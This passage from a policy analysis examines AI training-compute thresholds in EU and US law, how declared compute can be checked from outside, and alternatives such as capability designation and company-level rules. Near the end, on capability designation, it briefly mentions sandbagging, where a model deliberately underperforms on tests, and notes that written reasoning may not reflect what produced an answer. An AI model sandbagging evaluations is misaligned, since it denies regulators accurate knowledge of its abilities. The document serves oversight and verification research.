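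No clear case has been found so far, but that gives only limited reassurance about the next definition. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warn that every definition gives developers a reason to build models that "comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting". They therefore expect that regulators will often have to reassess the term "cumulative compute".

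The same study lists resistance to circumvention as one advantage of counting training compute, because a developer that trains with less compute gets a weaker model. Erben and colleagues limit this claim to "the current training paradigm". Avoiding the count becomes easier when a developer can recover the lost ability with inference compute or by training the model to imitate a teacher model whose training compute isn't counted.

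The remedy for a gap therefore depends on its cause. Officials can address an omission with a better estimate, because correcting an emission factor doesn't change how valves leak. When people have moved an activity to avoid the count, officials need a rule that still works once people know what it counts and try to avoid it.

World Bank researchers who track flares by satellite confirmed that the heat from neighbouring flares adds up in the data. An operator therefore couldn't hide a flare burning 12,000 cubic metres a day by replacing it with two side by side that burn 6,000 each, even though each would be too small to detect alone. Enclosing the flame might still hide it.

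Once people know that a count leaves something out, they can shift activity there. When lawmakers chose their compute thresholds, they lost little by leaving out inference for users, and developers had little reason to exploit the omission. Researchers have since published estimates of how much inference can substitute for training, and any developer can use them to plan.

A company planning to train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could stop just short of 10²⁵ instead. At the 2023 exchange rates between training and inference compute, it could make up the difference with about 20–50% more inference per answer. Reducing a 10²⁶ FLOP training run to the same level would require 10 to 125 times as much inference. Deliberate avoidance therefore makes most sense for models that would otherwise slightly exceed a threshold, especially those with few users. For a popular model, even 20% more computation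 on every answer could soon cost more than complying with the law.

If developers were avoiding the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, their models would bunch just below it. Without avoidance, about as many models should fall between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP as between 10²⁵ and 1.25 × 10²⁵, since both ranges span a factor of 1.25. Fifteen models in the lower range and three in the upper would suggest avoidance. But few developers publish their compute totals, and that split would not show whether they had trained their models differently or used the EU's 30% margin to report lower numbers.

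## How declared compute can be checked from outside

Researchers could check methane inventories because all sources, listed or not, emit into the same atmosphere. A tank hatch in Texas and the cattle grazing beside it both add methane to the air, and an aircraft overhead measures that gas in kilograms an hour, which converts directly into the tonnes used in inventories.

Joel Christoph's February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed tradable permits for large training runs. The proposal relies on compute being a physical quantity that outsiders can verify, "much as carbon emissions can be measured at the smokestack".

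### Smokestacks and open hatches

Checking declared compute is quite similar to checking a power station's carbon dioxide emissions. Nearly all of the carbon dioxide leaves through a chimney, and the company has receipts for the fuel. Computation also happens in a few large places and costs money, and Christoph notes that cloud companies already track it by the chip-hour. Methane is harder to compare because it can escape by accident, such as when oil workers leave hatches open, while no company performs 10²⁵ operations unintentionally.

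Much of the methane missing from inventories escaped from hatches, valves and pipelines, so even a perfect meter on every smokestack would have missed it. The AI equivalent is computation that the regulator isn't measuring, such as work done in an unlisted data centre or a training run that a developer has split between several cloud companies. Christoph acknowledges that "Compute is not harm" and that split workloads are a problem.

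An instrument downwind can detect methane that nobody metered, but computation leaves no comparable trace. Chips turn electricity into heat, and the heat from training is the same as the heat from answering customers' questions or simulating the climate. An outsider can't learn much from the finished model either, because a file of 500 billion parameters is the same size whether the developer trained it on one trillion tokens or twenty. Outsiders therefore have to measure the computation while it is happening or rely on records.

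Capability is even harder to check from outside than compute. Researchers can measure all the methane over a gas basin and subtract what companies reported, even if they can't tell who released the rest. They can't do this for AI capability, because it doesn't collect in one place where it can be measured and has no common unit. A score describes one model on one test, and adding the scores of two models that each get 50% doesn't measure their combined capability.

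### Comparing a developer's own estimates

The easiest check is to compare the results of the two formulas for training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both. For 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, shows how the comparison works. DeepSeek (2024) reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and that pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The design formula gives:

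6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is close to the earlier estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ from the company's chip-hours. But that estimate assumed the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. Language model training typically achieves 20–60%, which gives a range of 1.9 to 5.7 × 10²⁴ for the same chip-hours. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips can process about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed in the estimate.

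The two estimates are so imprecise that a twofold gap between them doesn't prove non-compliance. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of it. They also recognise that the check can't detect fraud, because the developer supplies both sets of figures. If a developer used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP but reported half the tokens in one formula and half the chips in the other, the two estimates would agree at 9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold.

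The comparison is therefore mainly useful for catching mistakes and careless lies. The European Commission can run it because it has the power to demand the figures, but the public often can't. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public information about which chips trained more than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site. Anyone can download an open model and count its parameters, but the file doesn't show how many tokens the model was trained on.

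A third estimate, from electricity use, would make it harder for developers to keep false figures consistent. The EU already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. That figure is most useful if an electricity supplier can confirm it.

### Records that somebody else keeps

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and whether a fast network connected them. Tens of thousands of connected chips running for weeks are good evidence of a large training run. Data on traffic between the chips could help distinguish training from other work.

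The bill alone gives only an upper limit on training compute. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days and runs them at 40% of peak speed performs about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That compute could have trained one model above the EU threshold or three models below it, or it could have been used to answer users' queries.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which cloud companies add up a customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold. But a customer that splits a training run among three companies might not trigger a warning at any of them. Identity checks like those banks use against money laundering could help regulators connect the parts of the run. President Biden's revoked order included a basic version of these checks for foreign customers of US cloud companies.

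Erben and colleagues point out that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so EU officials would need help from other governments. The records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google. This check is better suited to Anthropic's use of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI lists the owner as SpaceXAI, which develops competing models and so has less reason to help hide a training run, although it does have an interest in keeping Anthropic as a customer.

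Financial accounts can also put an upper limit on a developer's training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in a year. At $2 per chip-hour, with H800 chips running at a quarter of their peak speed, that would buy about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. MiniMax therefore had enough money to train a model above the EU threshold, but probably not one above 10²⁶ FLOP. The filing doesn't show what MiniMax trained, but Denain and Wu estimate that 22.6% of the money went to the final training runs of all its released models combined.

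### Estimating a data centre's size from above

Checking by satellite image is the closest to the methane method, because it doesn't require the operator's permission. AI chips produce so much heat that most modern AI data centres have large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers count the units and their fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and work out how much power the computers inside can use. Dividing that power by the power each chip needs gives an estimate of the number of chips.

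Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied this method to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too little cooling for powerful AI chips, which left four buildings with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred colours on some images showed that cooling fans were turning, and one image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. They judged from such clues that three of the four were operating.

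The estimate for those three is 170 megawatts, after allowing for racks that are probably empty. The images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened. They estimated roughly 113,000 Huawei chips with the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000.

Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be large when researchers misidentify the cooling equipment, as they once did at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where the model gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious external cooling. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity and omits many smaller sites.

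Other analysts also run this check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions one, SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells its estimates to private clients. The check has already contradicted a public claim. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Musk announced in January 2026 that the site had reached one gigawatt, but satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling.

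Musk's claim was too high, and overstatements are easier to disprove than understatements. An image can show that a site has too few chips to do what its owner says. But a developer that reports too little training can always say that it used the chips for something else.

### Why capacity doesn't reveal training

Horinger shows how much room that answer leaves. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site's peak speed as 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second. If the chips average 40% of that, they perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The amount that counts as training depends on what share of the chips the operator assigns to it:

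| Share of chips working on one training run for 90 days | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 2% | 10²⁵ |
| 20% | 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 5 × 10²⁶ |

A fiftieth of the site is enough to reach the EU threshold in three months, and a fifth is enough for the American ones. Training with 16-bit numbers would take about twice as long. The site could look the same from above in all four rows, because Huawei designed its main servers for both training and inference. A better estimate of the number of chips wouldn't help much, because even at the bottom of the range, with the equivalent of 36,000 H100s, the last row would be about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, still above the American thresholds.

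The split can also change within a day. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's description of its own system, in which every server answers users at busy times and some switch to research and training at night. A measurement of the split at noon would therefore be wrong for midnight.

Company-wide figures are only a little more helpful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. But research includes experiments and models that are never released, and Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. If half of a company's compute goes to research and a tenth of that to final runs, those runs use 5% of the total. An outsider who estimated the company's total compute correctly but assumed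 it all went to final training runs would overestimate the compute used for those runs twentyfold.

### Power meters and complete accounts

A power meter could help show whether a site is training a model or serving users, if the operator let a verifier attach one. In a large pre-training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Serving users produces no such steady pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter for a whole facility could distinguish training from serving in simulations, and that most ways of hiding the training pattern were ineffective or expensive.

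The method hasn't yet been tested at a real data centre. It detects a rhythm rather than training itself, and some inference in large batches has a similar rhythm. The study didn't cover training that doesn't keep its chips in step. Reinforcement learning may be especially hard to detect, since the chips spend most of their time generating attempts, which is the same work as answering users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that power use alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

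Measurements of the air can reveal methane leaks missing from an inventory. The closest equivalent for AI compute would be a complete account of what every chip did, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls "compute accounting". The operator declares all its workloads, and the verifier checks that they add up to the data centre's total capacity. A hidden training run would leave some of that capacity unaccounted for.

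A small error in such an account can hide a large training run. At Horinger, one percentage point of peak speed over 90 days is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so an operator that claimed its chips averaged 39% of their peak when they averaged 40% could hide a run larger than the EU threshold. Accounting for chip-hours is safer, with a declared job for every chip at every hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a register of workloads and re-running some of them at a data centre both sides trust, to confirm that they took place. Operators would have to open their logs for this, and the accounts would still cover only data centres that the verifier knows about.

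### A score too high for the declared compute

Outsiders can estimate training compute from a model's benchmark scores instead of from the chips. Erben and colleagues suggest using scaling laws to infer how much compute a model probably needed to reach its scores, and investigating models that do unusually well for their declared compute.

Suppose that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP average 40 points on a broad set of tests, those with 10²⁵ average 50, and those with 10²⁶ average 60. A developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that scores 57. A score of 57 corresponds to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than five times the declared amount. If models with equal compute often differ from the average by five points, the estimate could range from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶. That whole range is above the EU threshold, so an official would have good reason to question the declared figure.

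A model that scores higher than its declared compute would explain is like a methane plume over a site that its owner reports as clean. In both cases, an outsider can find the discrepancy without the company's records. The plume is stronger evidence because it consists of the gas the owner was supposed to report. If the measurement is sound and the gas comes from that site, the site was emitting methane. A high score is only indirect evidence of undeclared compute, since an honest developer can get one in several other ways.

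Better algorithms are the most obvious reason a model might score higher than its declared compute predicts. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as examples of developers getting more from less compute, and this check would flag a model like R1. Cleaner data has the same effect, as does reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's o1 demonstrated. A developer may also have trained the model heavily on problems like those in the test, or given it much more inference compute during the test.

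Distillation can produce the same signal. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic disclosed a large distillation campaign in which MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. A model trained on such material could score much higher than its own training compute would suggest, and under the EU guidelines its developer could truthfully declare a total that leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model.

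Retesting a model can't show whether its high score comes from a false compute declaration or has another explanation. When inspectors suspect a methane leak, an aircraft can fly over the site again, or approach from another side to rule out a neighbour's leak. A second benchmark may show that a model's first score was a fluke, but a model that really is good will score well again, however its developer trained it. Officials would have to look at training records to find out why it scores well.

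Researchers have to fit the comparison line to compute figures that developers declared or outsiders estimated. If most developers left out a third of their compute, the line would shift and none of them would stand out. The check can also miss a developer that used a lot of compute inefficiently and reported only some of it, because its mediocre model would fit the low figure.

Almost anyone with access to a model can test it, including government institutes, universities and competitors. The results are most useful for choosing which compute declarations to examine. Broad sets of tests are more reliable than single ones, because compute predicts the average score across many tasks better than it predicts the score on any single task.

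### People who were there

An employee may know things that meters don't record, such as why a run stopped just below a threshold, or whether a "failed experiment" in the accounts ended up in the finished model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer spread its training over relatively small clusters, which would be harder to find by looking for large sites.

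The EU's AI Act applies existing whistleblower protections to people who report violations. Erben and colleagues want safe channels for employees of cloud companies as well as developers, which makes sense because either group might notice an undeclared training run. But officials can't arrange for someone to come forward the way they can schedule an inspection. A company may also limit knowledge of a run to a few people, who may own a lot of its shares and so have a financial reason to stay quiet.

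An employee can also be mistaken about which operations the law counts, so officials would need to check the employee's account against other evidence. A specific tip makes that much easier. If an engineer says that a run used 8,000 chips at a particular site in March, officials can ask for that month's bills and electricity records instead of searching a full year of the company's records.

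## Whether to keep, widen or replace the threshold

A compute threshold can give officials an early look at each new generation of models, or it can help them keep watch over every model capable enough to be dangerous. Lawmakers rarely say which purpose they have in mind, but Erben and colleagues point out that the choice affects whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. A threshold meant for the newest generation has to rise because the largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year. One meant to catch every model at a given level of ability has to fall as better algorithms let developers reach that level with less computation.

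### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler mostly have the first job in mind. They accept that training compute is a very crude guide to danger. It predicts a model's errors, which predict its capabilities, which partly determine the risk, and each relationship is imprecise. They therefore want crude measures to trigger only duties that impose little burden or are easy to reverse, such as notifying the government, running tests and taking temporary precautions. Which safeguards stay should then depend on the test results.

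Other laws already use thresholds this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates for society. A platform with 44 million may pose greater risks, but the user count gives officials a place to start.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, argues for keeping thresholds because they limit the cost of testing. Without a simple way to narrow the field, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which would hurt start-ups most. If developers released 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, five of them dangerous, and a thorough test cost $200,000, testing them all would cost $200 million. If a compute threshold picked out 40 models, including four of the dangerous ones, testing those would cost $8 million. Testing the other 960 to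 find the fifth would cost another $192 million.

That trade-off looks good only because the filter catches four of the five. If it caught only one, the $8 million would buy very little safety. Much of the argument about thresholds is therefore about how often dangerous models fall below them.

### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that this will happen more and more often. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score from a model with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Small models also routinely beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion.

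Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, also thinks nobody can say how much compute makes a model dangerous. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, but they are much worse at predicting when it will acquire a particular skill. Neither the US nor the EU explained why it chose its threshold. The Biden order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for biological models. One model exceeded it sixfold without seeming much riskier than earlier ones, and a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

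The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. By the 6 · P · D formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training one with 176 billion parameters on 0.4 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the smaller model in that comparison used more compute. A first filter also doesn't need to rank every model correctly, as long as the dangerous ones exceed the threshold.

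Hooker's objection that the numbers are arbitrary is harder to answer. Heim and Koessler's best reply is that a false alarm should lead only to a notification and some tests, so the number can be rough. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, add that the EU can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

Caputo doubts that this second route will make much difference. The Act leaves unclear which models officials should evaluate, and they have few staff. He therefore expects them to rely on 10²⁵ more than the word "presumption" suggests, even though nobody has justified that number.

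Heim and Koessler also predicted in 2024 that improvements made after pre-training wouldn't let a model skip several generations of scaling. The prediction has held up only partly. OpenAI's o3, for example, outscored the much larger GPT-4.5.

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that thresholds give companies one more reason to use less compute, which strengthens a trend that already works against the thresholds. The added incentive is probably small, since chips are expensive and every developer wants to save on them anyway.

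### Which models the thresholds catch

No official list of the models above either threshold seems to be public, so any check has to rely on disclosures and estimates.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 (2023) | Over 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Over 10²⁵, estimated | Yes | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | About 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
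| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 3.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 2 × 10²⁶, estimated | Yes | Yes |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Not disclosed | No |

The EU threshold clearly misses R1, which used about a third of the threshold amount of training compute. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, notes that R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The threshold also still covers Inflection-2, which other models overtook long ago. A filter can still be useful if it makes a few errors of both kinds.

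The American threshold does much worse at identifying leading models. It leaves out most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that Anthropic says were the most capable of their time. California's law partly makes up for this, because a large company must follow a risk plan if even one of its models is above the threshold. But the report required for each new frontier model still doesn't cover the company's models below the threshold.

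These figures also count against a 2025 proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶. They argued that 10²⁵ would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they wanted officials to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In 2026 the higher threshold would have excluded many of the most advanced models.

Their worry about workload was reasonable, though. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. The forecast of 81 now looks high if other leading companies have also been getting more from less compute. Erben and colleagues' own forecasts of the number above 10²⁵ at various dates up to August 2026 ran from 25 to 2,007, a range too wide for an office to plan its workload.

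Since part of the workload comes from old models, it might be better to let them drop off the list. Officials could release a developer from most duties for a model once it has been on the market for two years without a serious incident and has fallen well behind the leading models. That would save work without exempting new models. It would suit a threshold meant to give early notice, but not one meant to keep every dangerous model under watch, because a model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears.

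### Thresholds that move by themselves

Officials could tie the threshold to the largest known training run and set it, for example, at a tenth of that run's compute. Forecasts suggest such a threshold would cover a fairly steady number of models each year. If Grok 4, at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, were the largest run, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would still cover Llama 3.1 but probably not Inflection-2.

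But one company could then change the threshold for every other developer. If a developer announced a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10²⁶, and most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below it although nothing about them had changed. Erben and colleagues recognise that developers might time their announcements to move the threshold. The researchers prefer continuous review by a permanent expert body, with formal consultations twice a year.

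Hooker proposes a threshold based on rank. Each year regulators would score models on an index of several measures, including compute, and examine the top 5–10%. The EU similarly defines people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the median, so the line moves with incomes. An index would also reduce reliance on FLOP, and officials would have some models to examine every year.

However, a developer can't know before training whether its model will make the top 5%, because that depends on what others release. Officials would lose the early warning that makes compute attractive. The top 5% would also grow from 50 models to 100 if hobbyists added 1,000 weak models to 1,000 existing releases. Covering a fixed number of models, such as the top 20, would avoid the second problem but not the first.

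### Counting more of the training

Erben and colleagues propose counting computation by default, so that officials don't need a new rule whenever developers invent a technique. Developers would count any operation that directly updated the finished model's parameters or created training material that depended on the model's state at that moment.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero shows why the second question matters. The program spent about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP searching for each move in its practice games and about 10¹¹ FLOP learning from that move. Counting only the learning would have left out more than 99% of the computation. Under the same test, the attempts a language model makes during reinforcement learning also count.

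Default inclusion would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train other models, even if the data stay private. This is an important exception, because the EU now counts that compute. Leaving it out would move the smaller invented model in the earlier comparison of legal definitions from just above the EU threshold to just below it.

The proposal would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless officials ask for it. Erben and colleagues chose that figure because estimates of training compute are uncertain by about as much anyway. If developers also left these operations out of their totals, a model trained with up to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be counted as below the EU threshold.

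A bigger concern is that 20% of the computation can produce much more than 20% of the capability. Officials who looked only at the large items could have missed the training that turned GPT-4o into o1. The cut-off makes sense for adding up computation, but developers should still have to name every kind of training they used, however small.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, goes much further and would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including failed branches and the training of its own teacher models. For the same invented model, the teacher alone adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That brings the total to 3.1 × 10²⁵, which is well above the EU threshold instead of close to it.

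The principles exempt models and data that anyone can download free, because a developer often can't find out how much compute went into them. A company could exploit this by publishing a half-trained model, then continuing to train it without counting the earlier compute. To close this loophole, Casper and colleagues suggest counting the compute used for anything the same developer released within the previous six months or so. The principles also exempt work done only to reduce risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that officials could audit.

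They also want a separate cost threshold, so that crossing either one triggers the duties. Generating text with a model takes a lot of computation but little money, while having experts write it takes little computation but a lot of money, so a developer who keeps one total low may push up the other. New York's original law applied only to models that exceeded both a compute figure and a cost figure, which made it easier to escape.

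Clear accounting would settle many uncertainties in the California and New York definitions. It would also add paperwork, and officials would struggle to check some entries, as they already do with declared compute. Neither proposal covers inference for users. Casper and colleagues treat the creation of scaffolding as part of development, but building scaffolding takes very little computation compared with what the scaffolding can help a model do.

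### Adding inference to the total

Transformer suggests that lawmakers could also count inference compute, but that total would mostly measure how much a model is used. Suppose a modest chatbot uses 50 billion parameters per token and writes 500 tokens for each of a billion questions a day. At two operations per parameter, that is 5 × 10²² FLOP a day, so the chatbot would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 200 days on inference alone. Yet a single long session in which a model did something dangerous for the first time would barely add to the total.

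Popularity can be a good reason to regulate a model, because a fault in a widely used model affects more people. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to account for this. But counting users would address a different risk from the one the compute threshold addresses, and officials would learn the count only after release.

### A lower threshold for reasoning models

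Ord suggests a way to allow for inference without counting it. The law could cover any model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and any model above a lower figure, perhaps 10²⁴, whose developer trained it to make good use of extra inference. He warns that this would complicate the rules and make the threshold less clear, and clarity is its main virtue.

The evidence supports a smaller gap between the two lines than the hundredfold gap in his example. According to Ruiloba Portilla, reasoning models did as well on certain science and mathematics tests as ordinary models of similar scale would with ten times the training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates of 5 to 20 times for improvements made after pre-training in general. A tenfold gap would put the lower line at 10²⁴ in the EU and 10²⁵ in California and New York. R1, at 3.5 × 10²⁴, would then have fallen within the EU's rules.

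The main burden falls on smaller developers. Heim and Koessler put the chip time for a 10²⁵ run at about $7 million in 2024, so a run of 10²⁴ would have cost about $700,000, which many start-ups and some universities can raise. The distinction between reasoning models and others is also fading as developers train most of their serious models to reason. The lower threshold for reasoning models would therefore soon apply to nearly all developers, and lawmakers would in effect have cut the general threshold tenfold.

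A lower threshold could still be a good idea if crossing it meant very little work. A developer whose model reached 10²⁴ FLOP might have to notify officials and run a short set of standard tests, and take on the full duties only if the model scored high. The AI Security Institute's longer hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, so a first screening could cost far less than the $200,000 in the earlier example.

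### Designation by capability

The EU doesn't need a new law to cover a capable model below its threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act applies to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as its size, training data and number of users. Ord notes that California's SB 53 doesn't allow this because it defines a frontier model by its compute.

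R1 would have been a natural candidate, since it matched o1's reported results only four months after OpenAI announced o1. The Commission never had to decide, because its duties for such models hadn't started yet.

Designation addresses the capability itself, whichever mixture of pre-training, distillation and inference produced it. It resembles the US methane rules under which an outside measurement can start an investigation, regardless of the operator's own records. But officials get no warning before training, because the model has to exist and be tested first. Developers can also make a model do worse on a test on purpose, a practice called sandbagging. Even without sandbagging, a test can miss an ability if the testers use poor prompts or too little computation.

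Caputo's worry about staffing also applies here. If officials test only models that are already well known, they will miss a quiet release from an unfamiliar company. A quick screening of all models above a low compute line would give them a routine way to find candidates for designation. Officials would then use the threshold to choose which models to screen, and assign duties based on the tests, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended.

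The definition also ties the duties to whichever models lead at the time. Heim and Koessler read "most advanced" as a group that changes as models improve. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's network can still do so two years later, when it is no longer among the most advanced. Officials who want to control a specific danger would need a fixed test for it as well as the comparison with the best models.

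Some people would go further and drop compute from the law entirely, but courts and regulators would probably still use it. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that even without a formal threshold, they might treat training compute as a sign of how risky a system is. With a published threshold, developers at least know whether the rules apply to them.

### Tests with a realistic budget

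A test result depends heavily on how much inference compute the testers allow. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, the larger token limit made the best models' time horizon about seven times as long. The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet the Act's requirements, and according to Ord, it already calls for them to take inference compute into account.

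Caparelli Piochi wants to make the requirement more specific, with three additions to the Code:

- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for a single call to the model.
- They would run tests for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget they offer, as well as at ordinary ones.
- They would keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses and let auditors see them on request.

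The second proposal is the most useful, and developers could adopt it now. The first has a gap when the customer runs an agent, which may call the model hundreds of times for one task. A limit of 50,000 tokens per call does little to cap a task that uses 50 million. A developer would have to declare a budget for the whole task or admit that it sets no limit.

Records of a model's reasoning are less useful than they seem, because the written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to the answer. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges this, and also that the declaration works only where the developer runs the model itself, since people who download a model choose the budget themselves.

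Caparelli Piochi also says that total inference compute in agent use can far exceed training compute. That can be true of a whole service, but even a very long session uses only a tiny fraction of the training compute. The case for larger test budgets depends on what one session can achieve, not on total inference across the service.

Developers should probably test models at budgets above the largest they sell. Since the price of a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year, a test at ten times the usual spending gives a rough idea of the performance ordinary customers may be able to afford in a year or so. These tests will cost more and take longer, and they help only with models that some other rule already requires developers to test.

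### Rules for the company

Ord sees some merit in regulating companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan set out this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Under such a rule, a company that does enough advanced AI work has duties covering all of that work, and nobody has to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

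A rule that applies to companies deals best with models the public never sees. Ord points out that the EU's threshold triggers oversight only when a company puts a model on the EU market, so a developer could build a much stronger model and use it privately for research. He thinks companies should have to disclose what their internal systems can do and how they plan to improve them. A company rule would also cover a developer that kept every model below 10²⁶ operations.

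Lawmakers would still need a number to decide which companies to include. Suppose they chose $1 billion a year in spending on research computing. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million in the year covered by its filing, so the rule would exclude it no matter what its models could do. Lowering the figure to $100 million would include MiniMax, but also firms that use their computing for harmless research, unless the law also specified which kinds of research count.

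A company might also divide its work among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Casper and colleagues propose treating organisations that formally collaborate on a model as one developer, and the same approach would work here. California already combines its compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A company rule works best when added to a compute threshold in this way, because a small, efficient developer is most likely to escape the company rule.

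### A lab just under the threshold

Suppose a lab trains a reasoning model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, sells it in Europe, and offers a premium service that uses 100 times the usual inference compute on difficult problems. By 2023 estimates of how much inference can substitute for training, this could improve performance as much as using 10 to 100 times the training compute. On suitable tasks, the service might therefore perform like a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, unless the gains level off first.

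By contrast, a firm with six employees trains no models. It builds a security agent on another company's model, which took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and sells the agent to businesses that want to find weaknesses in their own networks. The table shows who would have extra duties under each rule if the EU adopted it.

| Rule | The lab's model | The small firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Present threshold of 10²⁵ | Nobody | Nobody |
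| Counting teachers and failed runs | The lab, if they add over 10²⁴ FLOP | The model's developer, if they double its total |
| Lower threshold of 10²⁴ for reasoning models | The lab | The model's developer, if it is a reasoning model |
| Designation by capability | The lab, once officials act | The model's developer, if the model qualifies |
| Tests with realistic budgets | Nobody, unless another rule covers the lab | Nobody, unless another rule covers the developer |
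| Company rule | The lab, if it is large enough | The model's developer, if it is large enough |

In the first case the duty clearly belongs to the lab, which trained the model, runs the premium service, and knows how much inference customers can buy. Only the lower threshold would reliably apply to the lab before training finished. Under it, the lab would notify officials, test the model at the largest inference budget it sells, and take on the full duties if the results resembled those of models above 10²⁵.

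Officials wouldn't have to show that the lab stopped training at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on purpose, which would require evidence that outsiders rarely get. If the lab let people download the model, it should test the model with much more compute than its own service allows, because it could no longer limit how much others use.

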